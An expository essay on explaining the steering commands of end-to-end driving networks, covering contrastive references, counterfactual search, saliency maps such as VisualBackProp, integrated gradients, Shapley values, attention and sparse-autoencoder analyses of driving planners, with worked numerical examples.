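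The previous command is a useful reference value when someone asks why the car suddenly moved. In the first image where the policy detects the van, the command rises from 0.010 to 0.012, and the van accounts for the whole rise. A thirtieth of a second later, the command equals the previous one, so this comparison leaves nothing to explain, even though the car is still steering round the van.

Behaviour cloning makes the human driver a natural reference, because training penalises any difference from a human's steering. But the policy and the driver face the same van and bend, so a difference between scenes can't explain the −0.001 difference in their steering. The driver may respond more strongly, adding 0.006 per metre of intrusion where the policy adds 0.004. In that case, the explanation lies in the policy's weights and the training that produced them. The same is true when a developer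 asks why this version steers differently from last month's. Attributing the output to parts of the image can't explain either difference, whatever reference value the engineer enters.

Letzgus and colleagues advise developers to ask the user for a reference value, since no single value suits every question. This is reasonable for an engineer but less realistic for a passenger, who would have to know that 0.010 is the usual command here. Miller acknowledges that getting people to state their foil may be difficult or even infeasible, and suggests inferring it from what is abnormal in the situation or from where someone looks or points. A car could also offer its passenger a comparison in words, such as "compared with just following the lane", and work out the reference value from a map.

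After an accident, the manufacturer should not be free to choose the reference once the results are known. It could report the van's contribution as a sixth of the steering to play down the van's effect, or as all of the steering to show how attentive its policy is. Investigators could prevent this by fixing the reference in advance or by asking for the contributions relative to several references.

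Using several references may also help engineers notice more. *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation* describes an experiment with 340 adults in which committing to one contrast made people less likely to discover other patterns that predicted the outcome. The task did not involve cars or neural networks, but steering explanations carry a similar risk. If every explanation uses the empty bend as its reference, the bend always contributes zero, and an engineer could read hundreds of explanations without noticing that the policy takes empty bends too tightly.

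### How far would the van have to move?

A foil is an alternative outcome, while Miller uses "counterfactual" only for an alternative cause. *Different Senses of “Contrastive Explanation”* (2022), a university blog post, connects the two with the example of a friend who bought a house because she had money and thought it a good investment, but would not have bought it if she had been poor. The foil is not buying the house, and the counterfactual is being poor.

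People can take the steering command they had in mind and ask what would have had to be different for the policy to produce it. Lipton points out that questions running backwards from an effect to its causes are peculiar, such as whether someone would still have struck a match if it had not lit. He agrees with Lewis that they are vaguer than questions that run forwards. For example, if the command had been 0.010, there might have been no van, a van closer to the kerb, or a gentler bend.

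Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, deal with the vagueness by looking for the smallest change. Their standard example is a person whose loan application fails with an income of £30,000 and would have succeeded with £45,000. A loan is either granted or refused, so the smallest sufficient change takes the applicant just over the boundary. A steering policy has no such boundary, and somebody has to decide how close to the target is close enough. A counterfactual explanation for a number can then be defined as the changed input x′ that is closest to the actual input x and satisfies

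|f(x′) − t| ≤ e

where f is the policy, t is the target command and e is the tolerance.

Suppose the target is 0.010 and only the van may move. In the toy policy, the van adds 0.004 for each metre it intrudes, so it may still intrude by e/0.004 metres and has to move 0.5 − e/0.004 metres towards the kerb.

| Tolerance (per metre) | Sideways difference after one second at 15 m/s | How far the van has to move | Command after the move |
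|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 cm | 47.5 cm | 0.0101 |
| 0.0005 | 6 cm | 37.5 cm | 0.0105 |
| 0.001 | 11 cm | 25 cm | 0.011 |
| 0.002 | 22 cm | 0 | 0.012 |

Doubling the tolerance from 0.0005 to 0.001 shortens the distance the van has to move by a third, although the policy hasn't changed. With a tolerance of 0.002, the actual command already counts as close enough, and the van doesn't have to move at all.

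The search also stops at the edge of the tolerance, because reaching the target would always take a larger change. In the sentence "if the van had been 25 cm closer to the kerb, the car would have steered as usual", "as usual" therefore means a command of 0.011, halfway between the usual command and the actual one. Giving the resulting command along with the change would be more honest.

One way to choose a tolerance is to decide how much sideways movement matters. If a difference of s metres after one second is acceptable at speed v, then e = 2s/v². If s is 5 cm, e is 0.00044 at 15 m/s and 0.00011 at 30 m/s. The van would then have to move 39 cm at 15 m/s and 47 cm at 30 m/s, even though the toy policy ignores speed.

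### Searching for the change

In practice, Wachter and colleagues combine the two goals in one quantity and minimise it:

λ(f(x′) − t)² + d(x, x′)

Here d is the distance between the inputs, and λ sets the weight on reaching the target relative to keeping the change small. The search increases λ until the output is close enough to the target. Curvatures are so small that λ has to be very large. If d is the distance in metres that the van moves, the toy policy needs λ = 250,000 to bring the command within 0.0005 of the target. With λ = 1, the search would leave the van where it is. An engineer who reuses a value of λ from a classifier could wrongly conclude that moving the van doesn't affect the command.

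Their method also applies to regression. One of their demonstrations uses a network that predicts law students' first-year grades, and they calculate what would have had to be different for a student to receive an average prediction. Letzgus and colleagues nevertheless describe the work on counterfactuals for regression as initial steps.

Spooner and colleagues (2021) took one of those steps in *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models*. A pass-or-fail test of whether the output is within tolerance can't guide a search that is far from the target. They replace it with a smooth score that improves as the output gets closer, and use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next input to try using a statistical model of the results so far. They also prove that deciding whether any counterfactual exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every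 case. For the toy policy, we can easily tell that a target of 0.008 with a tolerance of 0.0005 is out of reach if only the van may move, since removing the van still leaves 0.010. With a real network, a failed search might mean that no such change exists or that the search missed it.

### When several changes are equally small

If the bend may change as well, the command can fall to 0.0105 while the van stays where it is. The bend's radius would have to increase from 100 m to about 118 m, which lowers the lane curvature by 0.0015. Whether this is a smaller change than moving the van 37.5 cm depends on how one compares distance with curvature.

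Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that input typically varies in the data, and add up the results. Suppose the typical variation is 0.25 m for intrusion and 0.001 for lane curvature. Moving the van and making the bend gentler then each count as 1.5 units, as does any mixture of the two, such as moving the van 19 cm and widening the bend to a radius of 108 m. Infinitely many changes therefore tie for smallest, and a program that reports one has picked it arbitrarily. If curvature typically varied by 0.003 instead, the gentler bend would count as only 0.5 units and would be the single smallest change, so the passenger would hear that the car steered as it did because the bend was not gentle enough.

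One remedy is to show a few different counterfactuals instead of one, as Wachter and colleagues recommend. Another is to prefer counterfactuals that change only one thing. Spooner and colleagues let users add such constraints, including limits on which inputs may change. For steering, it seems sensible to hold the road fixed unless the question is about the road. When a van is in the way, people are unlikely to ask what the car would have done on a different bend. This also fits the research on abnormal conditions, since the van is the unusual part of the scene. But an engineer who suspects that the policy handles bends badly should hold the van fixed and vary the road.

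### Changing an image

PilotNet takes only pixels as input, not lane curvature or intrusion. The smallest change to the pixels that brings its output down to 0.010 may be a faint pattern spread across the whole image, invisible to a person and unlike anything a camera would record. Such a pattern would reveal a weakness in the network, but a passenger would learn nothing from it about the van.

Researchers have therefore used image generators, networks trained to produce realistic pictures, to restrict the search to plausible scenes. In *STEEX* (2021), Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues divide a driving scene into regions such as road, cars and sky, keep the layout fixed and change how the regions look. A user can choose which regions may change. This method could repaint the van but not move it towards the kerb. *OCTET* (2022), by Zemni, Chen and colleagues, represents the scene as separate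 objects, so the search can also change their positions, which is much closer to what the steering example needs.

Both methods explain driving models that choose between actions such as moving forward and stopping. The search succeeds once the model switches to another action, so neither experiment had to set a tolerance for a steering command. If the target is instead a command within 0.0005 of 0.010, the accuracy of the generator matters much more. The generator first has to reproduce the original scene, and its copy is never perfect. If the policy outputs 0.0113 for the copy instead of 0.012, the copying alone has changed the command by more than the tolerance. A model that chooses between "forward" and "stop" would probably give the same answer for the original and the copy. An engineer explaining a steering command should therefore run the policy on the unedited copy first and measure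 the effect of the edit from that output.

A generator trained on ordinary traffic tends not to produce strange images, so it may never produce the faint pattern or odd patch of tarmac that the policy responds to. A passenger needs a counterfactual scene that could occur on the road, but an engineer looking for faults has reason to search for counterfactuals both with and without the generator.

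## Explaining by pointing at the image

Finding a counterfactual for a camera image takes a search and usually an image generator. Colouring in the parts of the image that mattered is much easier, and a passenger can take in a picture with the van marked in red at a glance. Zablocki and colleagues say that these pictures, called saliency maps, answer a "where" question, while counterfactuals answer a "what" question. But "the van mattered" could mean that the network's units responded strongly to the van, that a slight change to the van would alter the command, or that the van accounts for 0.002 of the 0.012. Different methods support different claims, but their maps can look much the same.

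### PilotNet's saliency maps

NVIDIA's group developed a method called VisualBackProp to debug steering networks. Each convolutional layer of PilotNet produces several feature maps, which are grids of numbers (activations) that show how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position. The group reasoned that deeper layers hold less irrelevant information but have a coarser resolution, so they combined deep layers with shallow ones. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) give these steps:

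1. Average the feature maps within each convolutional layer, which leaves one grid per layer.
2. Enlarge the deepest grid to the size of the next one towards the image.
3. Multiply the two grids position by position.
4. Enlarge the result, multiply it by the next grid, and continue until the result is the size of the image.
5. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose the van has an average activation of 0.8 in a deep layer and 0.5 in a shallow one, while some leaves have 0.1 and 0.6. The leaves have the higher activation in the shallow layer, but multiplying the two activations gives 0.40 for the van and 0.06 for the leaves, so the van stands out.

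Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) report in *VisualBackProp* that one map takes 2.0 milliseconds to compute, fast enough to display while the car is driving. The maps mostly look sensible. They highlight lane markings and the bases of other cars, but not a nearly horizontal line at a crosswalk. On a road without markings, they highlight the parked cars along its edge. One map highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, although the group believed the training data contained no vehicle of that type.

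### A map without left or right

None of the five steps uses the steering command. The method starts from the last convolutional layer and ignores the three fully connected layers that turn that layer's activations into a curvature. Kobayashi and Enomoto (2021), in *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset*, therefore doubt that the method shows which regions contribute to the output.

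If an engineer reverses the sign of every weight and constant in PilotNet's final layer, the command changes from 0.012 to −0.012. The car now turns right on a left-hand bend, but the map is the same. A map like this therefore can't show whether the van pushed the command left or right. It also can't show by how much, because the last step in computing the map discards the scale.

The mathematics in the 2016 paper leads to the same conclusion. In a network without constants, the paper defines a pixel's contribution to the last convolutional layer as

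p × Σ Π w

where p is the pixel's value, Π w is the product of the weights along one path from the pixel to that layer, and the sum runs over all such paths. VisualBackProp instead computes

c × p × Σ Π a

where c is a constant and a is the activation of each unit along the path. Bojarski and colleagues argue that the difference is small in practice when the filters are small, because there are then few paths. But a weight can be negative, whereas an activation can't be, since the units in these networks replace negative values with zero. Having fewer paths doesn't bring back the missing signs. And even the exact formula stops at the last convolutional layer.

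Kobayashi and Enomoto extend the method through the fully connected layers by setting the largest 10% of the weights in each layer to one and the rest to zero. For an electric wheelchair trained to follow a short course, their maps highlighted the stop sign where it had to halt. Because this replaces positive and negative weights alike with ones and zeros, the maps still don't show whether a region raises or lowers the output.

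In current models, too, the most active units can differ from the most influential ones. Motzkus and Bernhard compared activation and influence for units inside GTRS, which scores candidate trajectories. In one scene, the most active units were largely different from those with the highest attributions for the chosen trajectory. One unit had a negative attribution because it favoured going straight over the chosen trajectory.

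### Moving the highlighted pixels

Bojarski and colleagues tested whether the highlighted regions control the steering. They took all the pixels where the map exceeded a threshold, widened those regions by 30 pixels, and treated the rest of the image as background. They then shifted the widened regions, the background or the whole image sideways and ran PilotNet on the result. For each size of shift, they plotted the median change in the predicted 1/r over 200 images.

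Shifting the salient regions changed the steering command in proportion to the shift, by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. Zablocki and colleagues read this as evidence that the salient regions causally affect the steering. That seems right, and the result rules out the possibility that PilotNet was steering mainly by the sky while the maps highlighted the road.

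However, the result applies to the widened regions, which are much larger than the highlighted objects. A lane marking two pixels wide becomes a strip 62 pixels wide. The widening is reasonable because, with PilotNet's filter sizes, a unit in the last convolutional layer can depend on a patch of 61 by 61 pixels, which extends 30 pixels on either side of its centre. But the test therefore can't show whether PilotNet used the van or the strip of road beside it. The 2017 paper also doesn't report how much of the image the widened regions cover, or what happens when regions of the same size are chosen differently. A program that only detects edges would also find lane markings and parked cars, and might have passed the same test.

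All the salient regions also move together. If the map highlights both the van and the lane markings, shifting both changes the command even if PilotNet ignores the van. Taking the median makes this error in the map harder to notice. If only five of the 200 images contain a parked van, the median will be almost the same whether or not the network responds to vans.

Another objection is that the test images are unnatural. Shifting the road markings but not their surroundings leaves tears and mismatched edges that no camera would record, and a network may respond oddly to them. The results are somewhat reassuring, because the torn images changed the command nearly as much as shifting the whole image, which leaves the scene intact. But to find out how the van affects the command, an engineer would still have to shift or remove the van alone and report the new command with its sign.

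### Sensitivity and contribution

Many other methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with a small change in each input. In 2020, Tampuu and colleagues described the size of the gradient as the most common measure of sensitivity, but found no notable use of it in end-to-end driving. Sensitivity differs from contribution, as it did for the rule that adds 0.004 per metre of intrusion, and the two can differ much more when a policy isn't linear.

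Suppose a policy moves left to make room for the van, but only as far as the free space on its left allows:

command = lane curvature + 0.004 × min(w, g)

Here w is the van's intrusion and g is the free space, both in metres. If w = 0.5 and g = 0.3, the policy adds 0.0012 to the lane curvature. The gradient with respect to w is zero, because the car is already using all the free space and would not move further left if the van stuck out a little more. A gradient map would leave the van blank, even though removing the van would lower the command by 0.0012.

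Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one. If x is the actual input, x′ is the reference and the path is a straight line, the contribution of feature i is

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

If the reference is the same road without the van, w rises from 0 to 0.5 along the path. The gradient is 0.004 until w reaches 0.3 and zero after that, so the van's contribution is 0.3 × 0.004 = 0.0012, which is correct.

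Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain among cooperating players. For an attribution, the players are the input features. The method adds a feature to every possible combination of the others and averages the resulting changes in output:

Rᵢ = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

N is the number of features, S is a set of features that doesn't include i, |S| is its size, and f(S) is the output when every feature outside S has its reference value. Letzgus and colleagues explain that this is the only division that satisfies four conditions. The contributions must add up (conservation), features with identical effects must get equal shares, a feature that never changes the output must get nothing, and a feature's contribution to a sum of two functions must equal the sum of its contributions to each.

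Integrated gradients also satisfies conservation, but the two methods can give different results. Suppose there is now 0.8 m of free space, so the policy adds 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.002, and the reference is a road with no van and no free space.

| Method | Van's intrusion | Free space | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.004 per metre | 0 per metre | not a curvature |
| Removing one at a time | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
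| Shapley values | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.002 | 0 | 0.002 |

The policy moves left only if there is both a van and some space, so Shapley values split the credit equally between them. Integrated gradients gives the van all the credit because, along the straight path, there is always more space than the van takes up. Letzgus and colleagues warn that integrated gradients covers only a small part of the possible inputs, so it may be biased. If the reference is the same road with 0.8 m of space and no van, both methods give the van a credit of 0.002, which is another reason to state the reference.

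Shapley values quickly become impractical for camera images. Letzgus and colleagues put the limit for an exact calculation at 15 to 20 inputs for most problems, and even a small image has thousands of pixels. An engineer can group the pixels into a few regions, such as the van, its shadow and each lane marking, but then has to decide what to fill a missing region with. Integrated gradients takes less computation, but the images along its path are strange. If the reference is a photograph of the empty bend, for example, they show a half-transparent van.

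Driving researchers now also apply integrated gradients to planned paths. *TuringPAI* (2026) does this for two versions of a driving model, using seven camera views and two example scenes. Both versions' maps highlighted broadly similar objects, but one version's maps were more concentrated and showed a pedestrian or cyclist at the front left more clearly. The paper presents these differences qualitatively. Numbers would also be useful, since the method can show how many centimetres of a planned sideways movement come from each region, which a heat map alone doesn't show.

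### Does attention explain steering?

Some networks assign weights to parts of the image as they calculate the command. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained such a network on about 16 hours of driving. Five convolutional layers like PilotNet's compute features at 200 positions in the image. The network gives each position a positive attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. It multiplies the features at each position by its weight, then uses the result and a memory of earlier images to predict 1/r. On unseen recordings, the mean steering error was within about 0.1 degrees of that of a comparable network without attention.

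Unlike a VisualBackProp map, attention weights are part of the calculation that produces the steering command. If a position's weight is close to zero, its features have almost no direct effect on the command. But a large weight only shows that the network passed the features on, since later layers may ignore them. Kim and Canny explain that attention has to cover everything that might matter, so it may select bushes where road signs often stand, and the rest of the network then has to distinguish them from signs.

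They therefore added a filter that groups the attention into blobs, blacks out each blob in turn in the camera image, and removes that blob from the attention map if the prediction gets no worse. The filter removed 62% of the blobs on one dataset and 58% on another. By this test, most of the highlighted blobs made no difference to how well the network steered.

Kim and Canny call the remaining blobs causal, but the test they describe measures prediction performance, not the change in the command. Suppose the human driver steered 0.011, the network outputs 0.012, and blacking out the van lowers the output to 0.010. The error is 0.001 both times, so the filter would remove the van even though it changed the command by 0.002. The filter can also remove either of two lane markings when the network needs only one of them. Recording the change in the command, with its sign, would be better.

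The weights are also coarse. The features at each position can depend on a patch 61 pixels high in an image only 80 pixels high, so a large weight near the van may partly reflect the kerb or the lane marking beside it.

In *Attentional Bottleneck*, Kim and Bansal (2020) show sparse attention maps that often highlight a plausible trigger for the car's behaviour and that change when objects are removed from the scene. They also show cases where the maps miss the correct cause, and suggest that the attention may have failed to explain the situation. When a map leaves out a cyclist, an engineer can't tell from the map alone whether the policy ignored the cyclist or responded in a way the attention weights don't show.

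*Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) compares raw attention with several methods that process it further, for a model that predicts driving actions. Raw attention did worst on both of the paper's measures of how much the prediction depends on the highest-rated 20% of the image. In one example, it marked flower beds and a distant traffic sign. These results are evidence against treating raw attention as an explanation, but they don't show that attention carries no information about the steering. Attention is probably best used as Kim and Canny first used it, to suggest which regions to test.

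### Maps that survive a change of network

A saliency map should depend on the network it is meant to explain. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Adebayo and co-authors tested this in 2018 by replacing the trained parameters of networks with random ones, or by training the networks on data with shuffled labels. Many methods still produced nearly identical maps, and in many cases the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector. People notice edges too, so such a map can look convincing whatever the network has learned.

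VisualBackProp must fail part of this check when applied to PilotNet, because randomising the three fully connected layers would make the steering arbitrary without changing the map. The maps do depend on the convolutional layers. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues show maps of one image at six stages of training a steering network, in which lane markings gradually emerge. The method can therefore show what those layers have learned to detect, but not how the network uses it to steer.

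Leavitt and Morcos also discuss a requirement from Sundararajan and co-authors that two networks with the same outputs should have the same maps. VisualBackProp fails this too. An engineer can multiply the weights and bias that produce one feature map by ten and divide the weights leading out of it by ten. The network's commands stay the same, but that feature map now counts ten times as much in the average. This rescaling makes no meaningful difference to how the network reaches its output, so the map should stay the same even if one wants explanations to distinguish networks that reach the same output in different ways.

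These weaknesses matter when researchers use maps to judge a network. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025), for example, trains a steering model on mirrored American recordings, fine-tunes it on Australian highways, and compares its maps before and after fine-tuning. If such fine-tuning mainly changed the fully connected layers, a VisualBackProp map would miss most of the change. Zablocki and colleagues add that an attacker can alter an image so that the map no longer highlights the important regions while a classifier's answer stays the same.

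A map can still help predict failures. In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni and colleagues (2019) trained a second network to predict the steering errors of a deliberately under-trained PilotNet from its VisualBackProp maps. According to Zablocki and colleagues, the maps worked better than the camera images, especially in adverse conditions. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) tests whether attribution statistics from three planners that use six cameras predict trajectory errors and collisions. A map that predicts errors could serve as a warning signal, but this would not show that the highlighted regions caused the command. For example, a map that turned blurry in heavy rain could predict errors well without explaining them.

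### Training for better maps

Instead of finding a better way to explain a trained policy, researchers can change the training so that its feature maps are easier to read. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, did this with TCP, a model that drives in the CARLA simulator using one camera. They added a term to the training loss that rewards feature maps for being active in different places:

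L = −Σ max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

The sum runs over positions in the image, and each s is one feature map's activation at that position. Each map's activations are rescaled to add up to 1, then multiplied by a factor that gives less active maps less weight. If two equally active maps both concentrate on the van, the sum of the maxima is 1. If one concentrates on a traffic light instead, the sum is 2 and the loss is lower.

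On a set of test routes, the driving score, which combines progress with penalties for infractions, rose from 53.1 to 61.9. Red-light violations and collisions with fixed parts of the scene each fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per kilometre, but stop-sign violations rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute that rise to the original model's slow, hesitant driving, which often obeyed the stop-sign rule by accident. On CARLA's public leaderboard, the new model again scored higher overall than the original, which they had retrained themselves. It had fewer red-light violations but slightly more collisions with vehicles (0.14 against 0.11 per kilometre).

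To measure interpretability, they computed maps from the image encoder's last layer with EigenCam, a method that finds the main pattern in the activations. They compared these maps with boxes around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. The original model's maps covered 6% to 9% of the boxes' area, depending on the simulated town, and the new model's covered 27% to 33%. But a map that highlighted the whole image would cover 100%. The share of the highlighted area that lay inside the boxes stayed at 1% to 2%, so the new maps must have highlighted much more of the image. Their overlap with the road also rose sharply.

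This measures plausibility, meaning whether the maps highlight what people think a driver should look at. It doesn't test whether those objects changed the command, or whether people could understand or predict the policy better. None of Lipton's kinds of transparency improved either, since the network is as large as before.

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn correlate the amount of saliency in the maps with the steering. For commands predicted directly, the correlation was 0.12 in the new model and −0.22 in the original. For commands derived from a planned path, it was 0.19 and −0.06. They take the positive values as a sign that the new model attends to relevant cues. But steering in this model runs from −1 to 1, so a policy with equally strong saliency on left and right turns could have zero correlation. The correlations are also weak. Saliency accounts for 1.5% of the variation in the new model's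 direct steering commands, less than the 5% in the original's, although Mirzaie and Rosenhahn claim an improvement.

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn conclude that better interpretability is closely related to fewer infractions. The two improved together, but the same change to the training may have caused both. More varied features could help a policy detect traffic lights whether or not anyone can read its maps. The benefit also depended heavily on the new term's weight in training. Four of the six weights they tried gave a driving score below the original model's 53.1.

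## Explaining by the parts inside the network

A saliency map can suggest that the van mattered, but it doesn't show how the network turned the pixels into a steering command. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for parts of a trained network, work out what each part represents, and test how the parts combine.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, credit Chris Olah with coining "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared in public in 2020. He wanted to distinguish his work on image networks from saliency maps, which many researchers had begun to doubt. The term now has four meanings:

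- Narrow technical: finding the causal mechanisms that lead from a network's input to its output through its intermediate representations.
- Broad technical: describing anything inside a model, such as its weights or activations.
- Narrow cultural: any research from the community that calls itself mechanistic.
- Broad cultural: any research on interpretability.

An engineer who finds a unit that activates whenever a van is in view has met the broad technical definition. If switching the unit off lowers the steering command from 0.012 to 0.010, the finding also meets the narrow one. Removing the van from the image meets neither definition, because the engineer never looks inside the network. Some researchers require a complete causal pathway from input to output, so the engineer would also have to explain how the pixels activate the unit. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this requirement would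 exclude most early work in the field.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions for an explanation, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) spells out. The explanation must be about the network itself, refer to real entities within it, give a continuous causal chain and make testable predictions. The rule "lane curvature plus 0.004 per metre of intrusion" makes testable predictions but fails the second condition because it refers to nothing inside the network.

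Other definitions are looser. The one in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes any study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that many people now count probing as mechanistic, although the technique is older than the term. Probing means training a small program to read some property, such as the presence of a van, from a network's activations.

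All of this differs from Lipton's decomposability, which requires each part of a model to have an intuitive meaning. A small decision tree has this property before anyone studies it. Mechanistic researchers usually start with a network that lacks it, and may explain one behaviour without explaining the rest of the network. They also have to decide whether a part is a unit, a group of units or a pattern of activity across a layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating that choice as a hypothesis to test.

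### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Suppose a van adds 2 to one unit's activity and 1 to another's, a dark patch of tarmac adds 1 and 2, and a cyclist adds 1 and 1. The pattern (2, 1) across the two units represents the van, which neither unit does alone.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns such patterns from the activations of the first. It turns a list of activations x into a list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds x:

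x ≈ Dz

Each column of D is a pattern, and each entry of z gives the strength of one pattern in the current scene. Training reduces the reconstruction error while allowing only a few non-zero entries in z, often by keeping just the k largest. Researchers then treat the entries of z as new units and try to label them.

Favoring few entries can lead to a wrong description. A van and a dark patch together produce (3, 3), which is also three times the cyclist pattern. An autoencoder that used as few patterns as possible would describe the scene as a cyclist and still reconstruct (3, 3) exactly.

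*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem using artificial activations generated from 3,200 known patterns. In the more realistic of its settings, four kinds of autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the patterns and the best recovered 43%. On a real language model, autoencoders with components fixed at or near random values scored about as well as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

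*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders can get similar interpretability scores on a trained network and on one with random weights. *SAEBench* (2025), however, found that autoencoders did much better on a trained model than on a random one by most measures that use labelled data. These experiments all concern language models or artificial data, but they give engineers good reason to test even a convincing-looking label on a driving model.

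### Switching off three units

Motzkus and Bernhard inserted a sparse autoencoder into GTRS, the driving model that scores candidate trajectories, just before the scoring stage. At that point, the model has one list of activations for each candidate. The version they chose has 256 units, of which at most 64 are active at once.

To label a unit, the researchers looked at the scenes in which it was most active or contributed most to the score. They also grouped units with similar activity and mapped each unit's contribution back onto the camera image. Several units responded to a car ahead, and the responses varied with the car's distance, type and colour. The researchers warn that the maps can mislead, since a unit may represent lighting or the layout of the whole scene, and they don't expect to find a clear meaning for every unit.

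GTRS has separate outputs, called heads, for qualities such as progress, collisions and traffic-light compliance. To link units to heads, Motzkus and Bernhard first estimated each unit's influence by multiplying the rate at which the head's output changes with the unit's activity by the difference between that activity and its average. They then took the units with the strongest estimated influence, replaced their activity with its average, measured the mean absolute change in the head's output, and kept those with the largest effects. This absolute change doesn't show whether a unit raises or lowers the head's output.

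The "car ahead" units influenced every head, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the model learned a correlation, because cars often queue at junctions. If so, which is plausible, the traffic-light head is named after what its designers trained it to predict, which may differ from what it relies on. The label "car ahead" could also be too narrow, if the units respond to queues at junctions. Editing the traffic light out of an image while leaving the car in place would help to distinguish between these explanations.

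Finally, they set three units to zero in every scene. They chose unit 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, and units 59 and 71 because both correlated with unit 177 and strongly influenced several heads.

| | Autoencoder unchanged | Three units off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
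| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Traffic-light compliance | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Without the autoencoder, GTRS scored 0.524. Inserting the autoencoder therefore cost 0.028, and the edited model ended up 0.069 above the original.

It is unclear how much of this gain would carry over to new recordings. The scores come from the evaluation set of NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, and Motzkus and Bernhard don't say that they chose the units on different data. They did hold out whole drives when testing whether the units encoded the car's speed and acceleration. There are about 2.8 million ways to choose three units from 256, so choosing and testing on the same scenes could favour a combination that scores well by chance. The risk is smaller than it would be in a search through all those combinations, because they selected units by their influence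 on the heads and don't report trying many combinations.

They also report no comparison with switching off three random units. This matters because the score varies a lot even among unedited autoencoders of the same type, which scored between 0.418 and 0.552 depending on their size. The best of these also beat the original model.

They also don't say what units 177, 59 and 71 represent. They call unit 177 potentially malicious only because of its effect on the scores. So a reader learns that removing the three units helped, but not what the model had been getting wrong.

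### A trajectory's score and a steering command

Motzkus and Bernhard calculate contributions to a trajectory's score, not to a steering command. The car follows whichever candidate trajectory scores highest, so a unit can change a score without changing where the car goes.

Suppose the model has two candidates for passing the van. One moves left, starts with a curvature of 0.012 and scores 0.80. The other stays in the lane centre, starts with a curvature of 0.010 and scores 0.75. The table shows the effect of switching off each of three invented units.

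| Unit | Contribution to "move left" | Contribution to "lane centre" | Scores with the unit off | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30 | +0.30 | 0.50 and 0.45 | 0.012 |
| B | 0 | −0.03 | 0.80 and 0.78 | 0.012 |
| C | 0 | −0.10 | 0.80 and 0.85 | 0.010 |

An explanation of the selected trajectory's score alone would highlight unit A, which contributes most to that score but has no effect on the choice. It would leave out unit C, which contributes nothing to that score, even though the car would stay in the lane centre without it.

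Explaining the difference between the two scores would be better, since A would then contribute zero, B 0.03 and C 0.10. This requires a foil to compare against, here the lane-centre trajectory. Motzkus and Bernhard's method can analyse other candidates, and they found that "car ahead" units had much more influence on the collision heads for trajectories likely to hit the car. But a difference in scores can't be converted into a curvature either. The margin here is 0.05, so removing a contribution of 0.04 leaves the command unchanged, while removing one of 0.06 lowers it by the full 0.002.

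### Units that change the path

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to explaining steering. Its planner generates 50 sequences of acceleration and yaw rate (how fast the car turns) and selects the one with the lowest predicted error. Yaw rate is speed times curvature, so at 15 m/s the van would raise it from 0.15 to 0.18 radians per second. The autoencoder has 384 units and comes before the steps that generate and score the candidates, so changing a unit can alter the paths themselves.

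Groups of these units matched the route instruction (straight, left or right) with 98.3% accuracy. The planner receives that instruction as an input, so the result mainly shows that the information is still present in the units. Gagvani and colleagues attribute 67% of the variation in the units to the instruction and the car's past motion alone, and the other 33% to the image, either directly or in combination with these inputs.

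They then increased the activity of one unit at a time and measured the change in the selected path. The first two rows of the table show the results for the best unit they found for each quantity. The last row covers 270 units and compares the effect of increasing each unit's activity with the correlation between its activity and that quantity in unedited scenes.

| | Braking | Sideways displacement | Curvature |
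|---|---|---|---|
| Effect, in standard deviations | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Scenes with a consistent response | 100% | 95% | 64% |
| Units whose effect had the same sign as the correlation | 57% | 60% | 40% |

The paper's abstract lists curvature among the outputs that change predictably, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for braking. A unit's ordinary correlation with curvature predicted the direction of its effect less accurately than chance. An engineer who labelled a unit "sharp bend" because it was active on sharp bends could easily be wrong about how it affects the steering. Hu and colleagues likewise distinguish information that a network represents from information that it uses.

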